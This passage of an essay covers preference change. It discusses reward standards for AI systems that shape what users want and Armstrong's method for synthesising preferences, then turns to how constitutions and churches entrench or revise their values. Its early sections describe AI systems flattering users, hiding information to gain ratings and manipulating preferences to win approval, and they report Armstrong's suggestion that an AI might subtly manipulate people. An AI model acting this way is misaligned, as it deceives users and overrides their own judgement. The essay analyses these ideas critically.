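| Real-time reward | The preferences the person has at each moment | The system can gain by changing her |
| Final reward | The preferences she ends with | Any change she ends up approving of is acceptable |
| Initial reward | The preferences she starts with | She may be unable to change, or may become very unhappy |
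| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping her improve on them, and it may still allow harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may have almost nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | Her preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still influence her badly |
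| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | The system may have to do nothing |

Some of these resemble methods already in use. Engineers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who have just read the chatbots' answers, which is close to using final reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that this training can encourage flattery, or hiding information that would lower the rating. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because it favours tactics like clickbait, which gets more clicks today but loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks further ahead has less reason to use clickbait, but it can also carry out slower kinds of manipulation.

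ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the most cautious. A policy π is acceptable only if

expected score of π ≥ expected score of doing nothing

according to every θ the person could reach. The system then chooses an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats, where beating it means scoring higher by some θ and lower by none. This can allow a great deal when a person's possible selves mostly agree. In Bob's case it allows nothing, since his original self objects to every conspiracy theory. One stubborn possible self can also veto a change that all the others would welcome, such as treatment for an addiction.

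These examples show that each standard can fail, but they are too simple to show how often that would happen in practice, and they don't rule out a better standard. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematics can describe a good influence. Suppose Bob is a timid man who hates the thought of swimming but would love it after a few lessons. The scores could be the same, yet many people would want the system to encourage him. Telling the two cases apart requires information that the scores don't contain. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, which would represent metapreferences directly. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist and welcome becoming a swimmer. This would help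 only if we knew whether to ask Bob before or after the change, since once he was a conspiracy theorist he would probably be glad that the system had influenced him.

### Manufactured approval

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to say which influence is acceptable. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to her identity, and abstract values. A system should try to improve her well-being within five limits:

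- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

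Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, but they are metapreferences in the ordinary sense only if the user holds them herself. Otherwise they are rules that designers impose on her behalf. The paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and it leaves open how to measure most of these quantities.

Reflective endorsement is the limit most relevant to choosing for others by their later approval. Let τ be everything that happens between a person and the system, and let θ at time T be her preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she would then be with τ. The rule is

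D(τ; θ at time T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

This is a reasonable way to detect regret, but a system can satisfy the rule by changing the person who does the judging. Suppose Bob's final dissatisfaction would be 2 if the system left him alone, because he found it a little dull, and 0 if the system made him a conspiracy theorist. If ε is 1, only the second option satisfies the rule, so the rule by itself would require the system to convert him.

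The other limits are meant to prevent this. Epistemic integrity would rule out converting Bob, at least if the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't rule out showing an altruist Carlsmith's novel, which contains no falsehoods but makes its readers selfish. The limit on influence is then the main protection, because it restricts how far her preferences can move even if she later approves of the change.

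As Kanwal and Tran write it, this limit has two gaps. They want to restrict how quickly preferences change, but their formula restricts how far preferences are from the baseline at any moment, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in an afternoon. They also compare average preferences with and without the system. If a system made a moderate user extremely left-wing or extremely right-wing with equal probability, the average might not change. They could close both gaps by measuring the change from each step to the next and comparing the full range of possible results instead of the averages.

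A limit on the amount of change also treats good and bad changes alike. It would restrict a system that turned a slaveholder into an abolitionist as strictly as one that did the reverse. Kanwal and Tran recognise a version of this problem. They say that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without intervention isn't suitable when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, and that protecting such a person's agency may require intervening.

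A person's later approval can still be useful evidence that a change in her preferences was good. It is weak evidence if the system could have produced that approval whether or not the change was good, just as Mei learns little from being convinced by someone who could convince her of anything. The evidence is stronger if the person also approved beforehand, or if she still approves after a long time away from the system. Both checks can fail, because she might have rejected a good change beforehand, and the effects of a thorough manipulation may last for years.

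### Combining a person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) pointed out that an agent that learns its future values while acting on its present ones may have a motive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong later tried to use people's metapreferences directly. His method takes a person's preferences as they are at roughly one time and combines them into a single utility function for an AI system to follow, which aims to remove the opportunity for manipulation.

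The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to build in the right assumptions. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because he expects it to be more stable than an inconsistent set of preferences. He aims for an adequate result and doesn't think there is an ideal one.

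He starts with basic preferences. He looks for these in people's mental models, because behaviour alone can't reveal what someone prefers. For example, a woman who imagines walking down an alley and fears being mugged has a basic preference for not being mugged. Basic metapreferences, such as "I want to be more generous", are the same kind of judgement, applied to a person's own preferences.

Only preferences that she has, or would have, in reasonable situations count. Armstrong would ask her short hypothetical questions that change her state of mind as little as possible, and would ignore what she might say under the influence of drugs or after a long effort to persuade her. Even a short question can have too much influence. *Resolving human values* gives the example of someone with no opinion about liposuction. He may come to oppose it if he first hears it described as a way for lazy people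 to cheat, and to favour it if he first hears it described as a way for efficient people to optimise. The system would therefore have to consider how his opinion would develop in a range of futures where nobody was steering it.

Each preference also gets a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and metapreferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* summarises the procedure as working down from the highest level, with the results at each level able to change how preferences at the next level are combined. A metapreference about the method itself, such as wanting one's values to be simple, can therefore affect the whole calculation.

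Armstrong combines most preferences about the world by adding them up. Someone who wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction may not mind if all their money goes to whichever cause it helps more. But someone who wants to be generous and to read interesting books would probably mind if the system arranged for them never to read again. For preferences about what sort of person to be, Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to whichever preference is least satisfied.

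### Bacon and slimness

The example in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* is a man who loves bacon but wants to stay slim. The following numbers are invented. Suppose he has ten breakfasts to plan. If B of them include bacon, his love of bacon scores B and his wish to be slim scores S = 10 − B. The weights are 0.6 for bacon and 0.5 for slimness, so the weighted sum is

0.6B + 0.5(10 − B) = 5 + 0.1B.

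This is highest when he has bacon every morning. Now suppose that he also wishes he cared less about bacon. This metapreference has a weight of 0.4 and gives his love of bacon an endorsement of −0.5, so it changes the weight of that preference by 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2. The weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the sum becomes

0.4B + 0.5(10 − B) = 5 − 0.1B.

He should now never have bacon. A metapreference with a weight of only 0.1 would have lowered the bacon weight to 0.55 and changed nothing, so a passing wish doesn't overrule a strong preference. But the result changes abruptly. He has bacon every day if the metapreference lowers the weight by slightly less than 0.1, and never if it lowers the weight by slightly more.

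With equal weights, the smooth minimum is

(e^(−B) × B + e^(−S) × S) ÷ (e^(−B) + e^(−S)).

The smaller score gets the larger multiplier, so neither preference can make up for neglect of the other:

| Breakfasts with bacon | Sum before the metapreference | Sum after it | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Under the smooth minimum, the best choice is bacon on five mornings. Using a sum could also lead to a compromise if each extra bacon breakfast added less pleasure than the one before, and Armstrong expects most preferences to be like this.

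It is less obvious how the man's metapreference should affect the smooth minimum. If we multiply the two terms by the adjusted weights, 0.4 for bacon and 0.5 for slimness, the best plan has about 5.2 bacon breakfasts, which is more than before. The formula depends mostly on the lower score, so its value rises when the more heavily weighted preference scores slightly lower than the other. Armstrong suggests moving the zero point of such a preference instead of changing its weight. If the man's love of bacon starts with 2 points, the two scores are equal at four bacon breakfasts, and the metapreference has the effect he wanted.

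Small choices of this kind matter more when they concern a person's moral values. Armstrong hopes that different reasonable choices will all lead to acceptable results, partly because a strong fear of some extreme outcome is itself a preference and will count against that outcome. In the breakfast example, a small change in the weights, or in how they are combined, can reverse a recommendation, but the example doesn't show that any of the results would be disastrous.

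The man may also reject the result simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong calls this the "You're not the boss of me" problem. He has suggested that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. One reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less, and that it would be better to let them change their minds. The reader seems right, since we could not use approval gained by manipulation to judge whether the method had worked.

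### Terrible metapreferences

The researcher Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. Armstrong's method uses each person's own metapreferences to decide that person's final values, and Dai thinks many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". He would be less worried about someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But another person might want to keep believing something whatever the evidence, or want whatever their group wants. If the method gives these wishes a lot of weight, it may permanently instruct a powerful AI to act on that person's mistakes.

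Dai also pointed out that people's metapreferences differ and will probably lead them to different values. If moral realism is true, those values can't all be right. He argued that if realism or relativism is correct, we need "metaphilosophical paternalism" to prevent a terrible outcome. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. The idea is that people who reason poorly about values should not have to live with the results.

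Armstrong replied that when someone's metapreferences are terrible, he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. This would have helped Huck, whose sympathy was better than his wish to be rid of it. It wouldn't help with a persecutor who enjoys cruelty and is glad that he does, because his ordinary preferences are cruel too. Armstrong also needs a way to tell which metapreferences are terrible. If he judges them by the persecutor's own attitudes, they will probably seem acceptable, but if he relies on someone else's judgement, the method already contains some of the paternalism that Dai wanted.

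Armstrong replied that moral realism is poorly defined. He said that some versions allow different moral truths for humans and AI systems, and that it wasn't much of a stretch to think they might also differ between people. He thought it unlikely that anyone would produce compelling reasons to follow a particular moral theory, but said he would defer to such reasons if someone did. Strong evidence for a theory could become part of the calculation, or people could learn of it and change their preferences. This works for people who want to follow good evidence, but the man who wants to keep his belief whatever the evidence would be unmoved, which was part of Dai's worry.

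Dai also pressed Armstrong on MacAskill. If MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, Dai argued, an AI that respects this metapreference has to learn to do philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach it that. Armstrong answered that one could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with his conclusions, but that Armstrong's own method would more likely produce something MacAskill found understandable and somewhat ad hoc. Armstrong would consider that adequate, but it would be a poor substitute for someone who cared more about finding the right answer than an acceptable one.

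Paternalism has a similar difficulty, because the people who decide which metapreferences are terrible have metapreferences too. For example, a committee of slaveholders might have corrected the metapreferences of abolitionists. Dai hoped philosophers would eventually agree about method as clearly as mathematicians do, so that a correction wouldn't simply impose one group's tastes on another. He thought there was only a small chance of this happening in time. Failing that, he wanted countries and companies to coordinate, so that competition didn't force them to lock in anyone's values before they understood how to reason about values.

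## Institutions that preserve or revise their values

The countries and companies that Dai wanted to coordinate already have rules about how they may change. A parliament may have to vote twice, with an election in between, to amend the constitution, and a church may hold that no later council can reverse a doctrine. Such rules resemble metapreferences and can affect many more people than an individual's metapreferences do, though it isn't obvious that a parliament or a church can have preferences at all.

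### Whether an institution can have preferences

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups can be agents. On their account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change things, and the ability to act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it organises its members' judgements well enough, but a simple majority vote on each question often isn't enough.

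Suppose Ruth, Tom and Mei run a lunch club and vote on the three beliefs they all held before they learned how pigs suffer:

| Belief | Ruth | Tom | Mei | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering matters equally wherever it occurs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is fine to eat factory-farmed pork | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eating farmed dogs would be wrong because of their suffering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

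Each member now has a consistent view, but the club has again adopted all three beliefs, and nobody can act on all three at once. The club could avoid this by voting only on the first and third beliefs and accepting whatever follows from them. It would then stop serving pork, although Ruth is the only member who thinks that eating it is wrong. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's view can be more than a summary of what most of its members think.

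The club's choice of method resembles a metapreference, because it determines how the club's values form and change. Even if clubs don't have preferences, the club's rule for changing its policies has the same effect as a metapreference, because it makes some changes easy and others hard. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such rules "rules of change".

The modest view is enough for most purposes, and it helps show one way institutions differ from people. A smoker's metapreference is his own, whereas an institution's rules may express the wishes of people who died long ago, and they bind members who dislike them. If every member of the club wanted to change the voting rule but they couldn't agree on a replacement, the old rule would survive even though nobody preferred it.

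### Amendment, entrenchment and expiry

Article V of the United States Constitution sets out how Americans may amend it. Two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states must then ratify it. Thirteen of the fifty states can therefore block any amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5 per cent of the population. Even so, Americans have amended the Constitution 27 times.

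Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully. Article V entrenches most of the U.S. Constitution in the weaker sense, but it originally gave slavery stronger protection. Until 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of enslaved people. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a handful of states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

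Two thirds of each chamber of Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, the country's constitution since 1949, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect certain principles, among them human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. The Basic Law's drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws that departed from the constitution. The Act passed with the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, though the Nazis got it by arresting some deputies and intimidating others. A clause like Article 79(3) probably wouldn't have stopped Hitler, but it would have made it harder for him to claim that he was acting lawfully.

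A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If they are evenly split, the law lapses, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994, and the ban expired ten years later because Congress didn't renew it. But a sunset clause doesn't guarantee that anyone will seriously reconsider the law. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

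### Jefferson and Madison on binding the next generation

Jefferson, in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789, argued that every law ought to expire:

1. The earth belongs to the living, and the dead have no rights over it.
2. A society acts by the will of the majority of its adults.
3. After about nineteen years, most of the adults who were alive when a law passed have died.
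4. So no law or constitution can rightfully bind people for more than nineteen years.

Jefferson took the number from a French table of mortality, according to which half of all people aged 21 or over would die within 18 years and 8 months. His main example was public debt. If Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed money from Genoa to eat and drink, on the condition that their successors would pay interest forever, Jefferson thought the successors would owe nothing. He thought the same reasoning applied to constitutions.

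Jefferson argued that laws should expire even if the living have the power to repeal them, because unequal representation, factions and bribery often prevent the majority from getting its way. When a law lapses by itself, the majority doesn't have to overcome these obstacles.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that the living inherit the earth along with improvements the dead made to it, and benefit from debts that paid for repelling an invasion, so they may owe something in return. He also had practical worries. A constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age gives it, and each renewal would encourage factions. If the term ran out before people agreed on a replacement, they might have no government. If property laws lapsed, those who wanted to restore them would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones.

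Both men thought that legislatures were easy to obstruct. Jefferson feared that obstruction would keep bad laws in force, and Madison feared that it would let good ones lapse. Which danger is greater depends on the laws. Both men owned slaves, but neither mentioned in his letter that most enslaved people would presumably have been glad to see the laws of property expire.

Madison also asked why a majority may bind anyone. He thought majority rule rests on an agreement, which people born later never made. Even under Jefferson's scheme, someone who turned 21 the day after a law passed could live under it for nineteen years without having had a say. Madison concluded that we have to allow tacit assent, which we may infer "where no positive dissent appears". On this view, a new generation can assent to a law by not objecting to it, just as a new adult can.

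This is a good reply to Jefferson, but silence shows assent only when people can safely object and be heard, and enslaved people could do neither. Madison didn't reject Jefferson's idea completely, and said he would like to see it used to keep the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors. Jefferson also made an exception to it. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he still denied that the dead have rights, but wrote that the "inherent and unalienable rights of man" are unchangeable.

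### Whether an amendment rule can change itself

Suppose the lunch club has grown, and its rules say that any change needs the approval of two thirds of the members. The members use this rule to replace it with one that requires three quarters. They seem to have done nothing strange, but the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that such a change was logically impossible. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's reasoning in a form that fits the club:

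1. A change to the rules is valid if and only if two thirds of the members approve it.
2. Two thirds of the members have approved the new rule.
3. So the new rule is valid, and a change is valid if and only if three quarters of the members approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, but a valid argument with consistent premises can't have a conclusion that contradicts one of them. So if a lawful change has to follow logically from the existing rules, a rule can't lawfully change into one that conflicts with it. If no higher rule can change it either, it can never lawfully change.

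Ross argued that the two rules conflict even if they apply at different times, because the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, and we can't drop a premise halfway through an inference. He suggested that an unwritten higher rule must permit the change, but then that higher rule could never change.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) accepts that using an amendment clause to amend itself involves a contradiction, but denies that this matters. He thinks a rule is law because citizens and officials accept it as law, whether or not it follows logically from earlier rules. Forty-seven of the fifty American states had used their amendment clauses to amend those same clauses, and no court had ever struck down such a change. Suber adds that if every law needed an earlier law to authorise it, no legal system could have begun.

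A related question is whether a lawmaker can permanently limit its own power. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A lawmaker with continuing power can do anything except permanently limit that power, while one with self-embracing power can do even that. A person who is open to all arguments except those against her own openness is like a lawmaker with continuing power.

Some rules also declare themselves unchangeable. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Without the words "nor this sentence", people could delete the sentence first and then change rule R. Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't mention itself, but most German lawyers think it also protects itself. Otherwise, they argue, the clause would be pointless, because parliament could repeal it and then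 abolish democracy by an ordinary amendment.

On Suber's theory, even a rule that protects itself is law only as long as people accept it. If Germans and their judges came to accept the repeal of Article 79(3), the repeal would be lawful. The article therefore can't guarantee that Germany will remain a democracy, though it can give judges and citizens a clear reason to resist. Suber's theory also implies that a dictator's constitution becomes law once enough people accept it. He allows for this because he thinks an immoral law can still be a law.

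### The House gag rule

Legislators can also protect a policy without entrenching it, by refusing to hear arguments against it. In the 1830s, American abolitionists sent Congress large numbers of petitions, including 130,000 in a single year. Many asked for an end to slavery in the District of Columbia, which Congress governed directly. In May 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 for a resolution from a committee led by Henry Pinckney of South Carolina. It required the House to lay all petitions about slavery "upon the table without being debated, printed, read or referred" (DocsTeach, *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams Holding the Gag Rule Unconstitutional*). Opponents called the resolution the gag rule.

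Southern members wanted to keep slavery off the agenda, and most northern Democrats voted with them. According to *Gag Rule in Congress* (Gruberg, 2009), these northerners argued that the petitions were inflammatory, threatened the Union and took up too much time. A legislature has limited time, and Good's theorem applies only when learning takes no time or other resources. But the House could have saved time by sending the petitions to a committee. Instead it set them aside because of their subject, before anyone could find out whether they contained a good argument.

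The best-known opponent of the rule was John Quincy Adams, a former president then representing Massachusetts, who had previously avoided the fight over slavery. The day after the vote, he moved to record in the House's journal that the rule was unconstitutional, and he later tried to have it struck out at the start of each session. He also looked for ways around it. The Bill of Rights Institute's *John Quincy Adams and the Gag Rule* describes how he had the clerk read the Declaration of Independence aloud, then said he rested a petition on it. In 1837 he asked the Speaker whether the rule covered a petition that seemed to come from enslaved people. After several days of uproar, the House resolved by a large majority that slaves had no right to petition. Kitcher's democratic contractualism would have given enslaved people an equal part in the conversation.

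The original rule lasted for only one session, so the House had to keep renewing it. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, it became a standing rule in 1840. The new version was stricter, because the House now refused even to accept antislavery petitions, but it passed by only 114 votes to 108. The House repealed it on 3 December 1844 by 108 votes to 80.

Jenkins and Stewart (2019), in *Causal inference and American political development*, conclude that the House gag rule on antislavery petitions backfired. Opponents successfully presented the rule as an attack on white northerners' own right of petition, so even northerners who cared little about enslaved people could object to it. By 1844 many northern Democrats had given in to pressure from voters. *Meaning of the right of petition*, a dissertation on northern opinion, likewise finds that the rule led to more petitions, encouraged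 abolitionists and provoked outrage in the northern press.

Some of this might have happened without the rule, since the petition campaign was already growing before 1836 and antislavery feeling in the North might have continued to rise. The new argument also shifted attention from slavery to the right to petition, which a man could defend while remaining indifferent to slavery. After the repeal, the House could hear abolitionists again, but that didn't mean their arguments persuaded slaveholders. Slavery lasted another 21 years and ended only after a civil war.

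The Senate never adopted a gag rule, but senators regularly avoided antislavery petitions by tabling the question of whether to receive them. This had much the same effect as the House's rule but gave opponents a less obvious target.

### Quakers and Catholics

Quakers in Britain have no creed, and they expect to rewrite their book of discipline, *Quaker Faith and Practice*, about once a generation. One of its questions for members is whether they are open to new light, whatever its source. The Roman Catholic Church also expects its understanding of doctrine to develop, but it regards some of its teaching as final. In 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that when a pope formally defines a doctrine of faith or morals for the whole Church, the definition is "irreformable". The Church regards this declaration as final too.

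Quakers turned against slavery earlier than most Christians, but the change was slow. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slaveholding. Their local meeting referred it to a higher one, and it eventually reached the yearly meeting, which declined to judge it. Philadelphia's yearly meeting didn't forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. Quakers decide without voting, and the clerk records a decision only when the meeting is broadly united. Slaveholding members could therefore delay a change for decades, even in a body that welcomed new religious insight.

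Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, but many Catholic theologians went on defending some kinds of slavery. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council listed slavery among the practices that dishonour human life. The doctrine that some papal definitions are final can't explain this delay, because theologians generally agree on only two definitions that meet the First Vatican Council's conditions, and both are about the Virgin Mary. Other teachings have changed since. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Church's catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible, which he presented as a development of earlier teaching, not a reversal.

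The two bodies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much about finality in general. But it suggests that an institution's official attitude to change is a poor guide to how easily its values change. We also need to know which values its final teachings cover and who can block a change.

### The case for keeping values revisable

Karl Popper defended gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, summarises his criticisms of "Utopian" reformers, who want to rebuild society to match an ideal plan:

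- Rebuilding a society disrupts so many lives that the planners will need great power to overcome resistance, which is likely to lead to dictatorship.
- The work will take generations, and later leaders may reject the original plan.
- Nobody knows enough to predict the effects of changing everything at once.

Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means tackling the most urgent evils one at a time, through limited reforms such as a new kind of health insurance. If a reform fails, people can see what went wrong and undo it. Alexander finds some support for Popper in the Soviet Union, where funeral directors had to make as many coffins as planners told them to, even when fewer people died than expected.

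Alexander nevertheless thinks Popper offers a false choice between small reforms and total reconstruction. Some problems are so connected that people have to tackle them together. Alexander compares society to a climber in a mountain range who takes only upward steps. The climber may get stuck on a low peak, because he would have to go down first to reach a higher one. Similarly, people who reformed slavery one cruelty at a time might have made it milder without ever ending it.

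Popper's method also requires people to agree about which evils are urgent, and slaveholders didn't count slavery as one. So his argument more clearly supports changing failed policies than changing values. It supports changing values indirectly, because a society that listens to complaints about its policies will sometimes learn that its values are at fault.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values comes to govern the world for an extremely long time. Every past society had some values that now seem terrible, so it would be surprising if ours had none. If the Romans had been able to fix their values permanently, we might still have slavery. MacAskill therefore wants a world that preserves many moral views and lets people change their minds in response to good arguments. He admits this is paradoxical, since people may have to lock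 in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent anyone from locking in a single set of values.

A recent argument in social-contract theory applies Kreps's preference for flexibility to the rules of a society and reaches a similar conclusion from self-interest. Even someone who knows how rich or powerful she is rarely knows what she will value in twenty years, so she has a lasting reason to prefer rules that keep her options open. An older version of the argument relied on people not knowing how rich or powerful they would become, but people usually find that out, and those who have done well then lose their reason to agree to fair rules.

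Suppose a town can ban tall buildings permanently, allow them permanently, or allow them for ten years and then review the decision. One resident wants the ban but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will come to care more about cheap housing, perhaps when her children need homes. If she would then lose 10 by being stuck with the ban, her expected loss from a permanent ban is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should prefer the review if she would lose less than 2 from it. Her neighbour wants tall buildings but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will come to prefer a quiet street. If he would then lose 10 from permanent permission, his expected loss is 3. If each of them would lose 1 from the review, both should choose it, although they still disagree about tall buildings. After the review, the town could refuse to allow more towers, but it couldn't easily undo those already built.

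The argument doesn't work for someone who is certain that her values won't change, because her expected loss is 0. If Quoidbach and colleagues are right that most people underestimate how much they will change, many may think the argument doesn't apply to them. A resident might also pretend to be certain to get a better deal. The argument covers only the people who make the agreement, so it gives slaveholders no reason to consult the people they enslave, and it leaves out future generations.

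### The case for entrenchment

If a majority vote can revise every value, it can also revise the rights that protect people from the majority. People often need these rights most when they are least popular, as Jews did in Germany in 1933. The usual answer to Popper and MacAskill is that some rights should be protected from any temporary majority, even if this makes a few good changes harder.

Entrenchment can also protect hard-won gains. Abraham Lincoln freed many enslaved people by a wartime proclamation, but he feared that it might have no legal force after the war. He therefore pressed Congress to propose the amendment that abolished slavery. A later Congress could have repealed an ordinary law by a simple majority, but bringing slavery back now would require the approval of three quarters of the states.

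But entrenched rules protect people only if someone enforces them. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states still used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The federal government had largely stopped trying to prevent this, which fits Suber's view that law depends on what people and officials accept.

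Entrenchment also protects whatever its drafters value. In the 1857 *Dred Scott* case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the western territories, partly on the grounds that a ban would deprive slaveholders of property the Constitution protected. Ending slavery lawfully would have been even harder if the states had ratified the amendment proposed in 1861.

The case for entrenchment is stronger for rules that help people discover and correct mistakes. The First Amendment protects the right to petition, and Adams used that right to attack the gag rule. If a legislature is wrong to entrench free speech, critics can say so and campaign for a change, but if it is wrong to ban criticism, it may never find out. For a similar reason, a person should demand a stronger argument for closing her mind than for an ordinary change.

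Some moral conclusions also qualify for entrenchment because abandoning them would make the mistake harder to correct. A country that brought back slavery would take away its victims' votes and freedom to speak, so the people with the strongest objections would be least able to voice them. People who pay a mistaken tax can still vote against it. Entrenching human dignity therefore seems easier to justify than entrenching a tax rate, even for someone who thinks her society is often wrong about morality.

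### How long constitutions last, and what this shows

Most constitutions don't last long, even though entrenchment is meant to preserve them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) studies how long national constitutions last and what ends them. According to the Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, Elkins and colleagues found that only half last more than nineteen years, the same as Jefferson's limit. The book's publisher gives the figure as nine years, so the exact number is uncertain. In *How old is your constitution?*, a review of the book, Nardi suspects that the average lifespan would be at least slightly higher without Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which have replaced their constitutions many times.

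*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, reported that wars and other crises make constitutions more likely to fail, and identified ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a major threat. Their book argues that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed and fairly easy to amend, and if many groups take part in making and enforcing them.

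Norway's constitution of 1814 is one of the best examples of flexibility. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and that Ginsburg and Melton attributed Norway's success to how easy its constitution is to change. Norwegians still can't change it on impulse, because members of parliament have to propose an amendment before an election and two thirds of the new parliament have to approve it afterwards. This gives voters time to react, much as Mei gives herself a month before she accepts a persuasive argument.

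These findings don't prove that flexibility makes constitutions last, because peaceful countries may find it easier both to amend their constitutions and to keep them. The United States Constitution is very hard to amend and has lasted even longer than Norway's, though judges have often changed its effect by reinterpreting it. A constitution may also last as a document without preserving its original values, if people amend it until little of the original text remains.

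A constitution's survival doesn't show that its values are good or improving. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that small religious communities with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace most of modern culture. If they did, their way of life would have proved better at surviving, but someone who thought it unjust to women would have no reason to change her mind. Similarly, a constitution may last because it is fair, because it is vague, or because the people it harms can't change it.

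Norway's original constitution barred Jews from entering the country. The poet Henrik Wergeland campaigned against the ban, and parliament rejected several proposals to remove it before doing so in 1851. Removing the ban improved the constitution, which would probably have survived without the change. How long a constitution lasts doesn't show whether its values are good. Germany's 1919 constitution guaranteed women the vote, but Hitler had destroyed that constitution in practice within fourteen years. The United States Constitution has lasted much longer, even though it protected slavery for 76 years.
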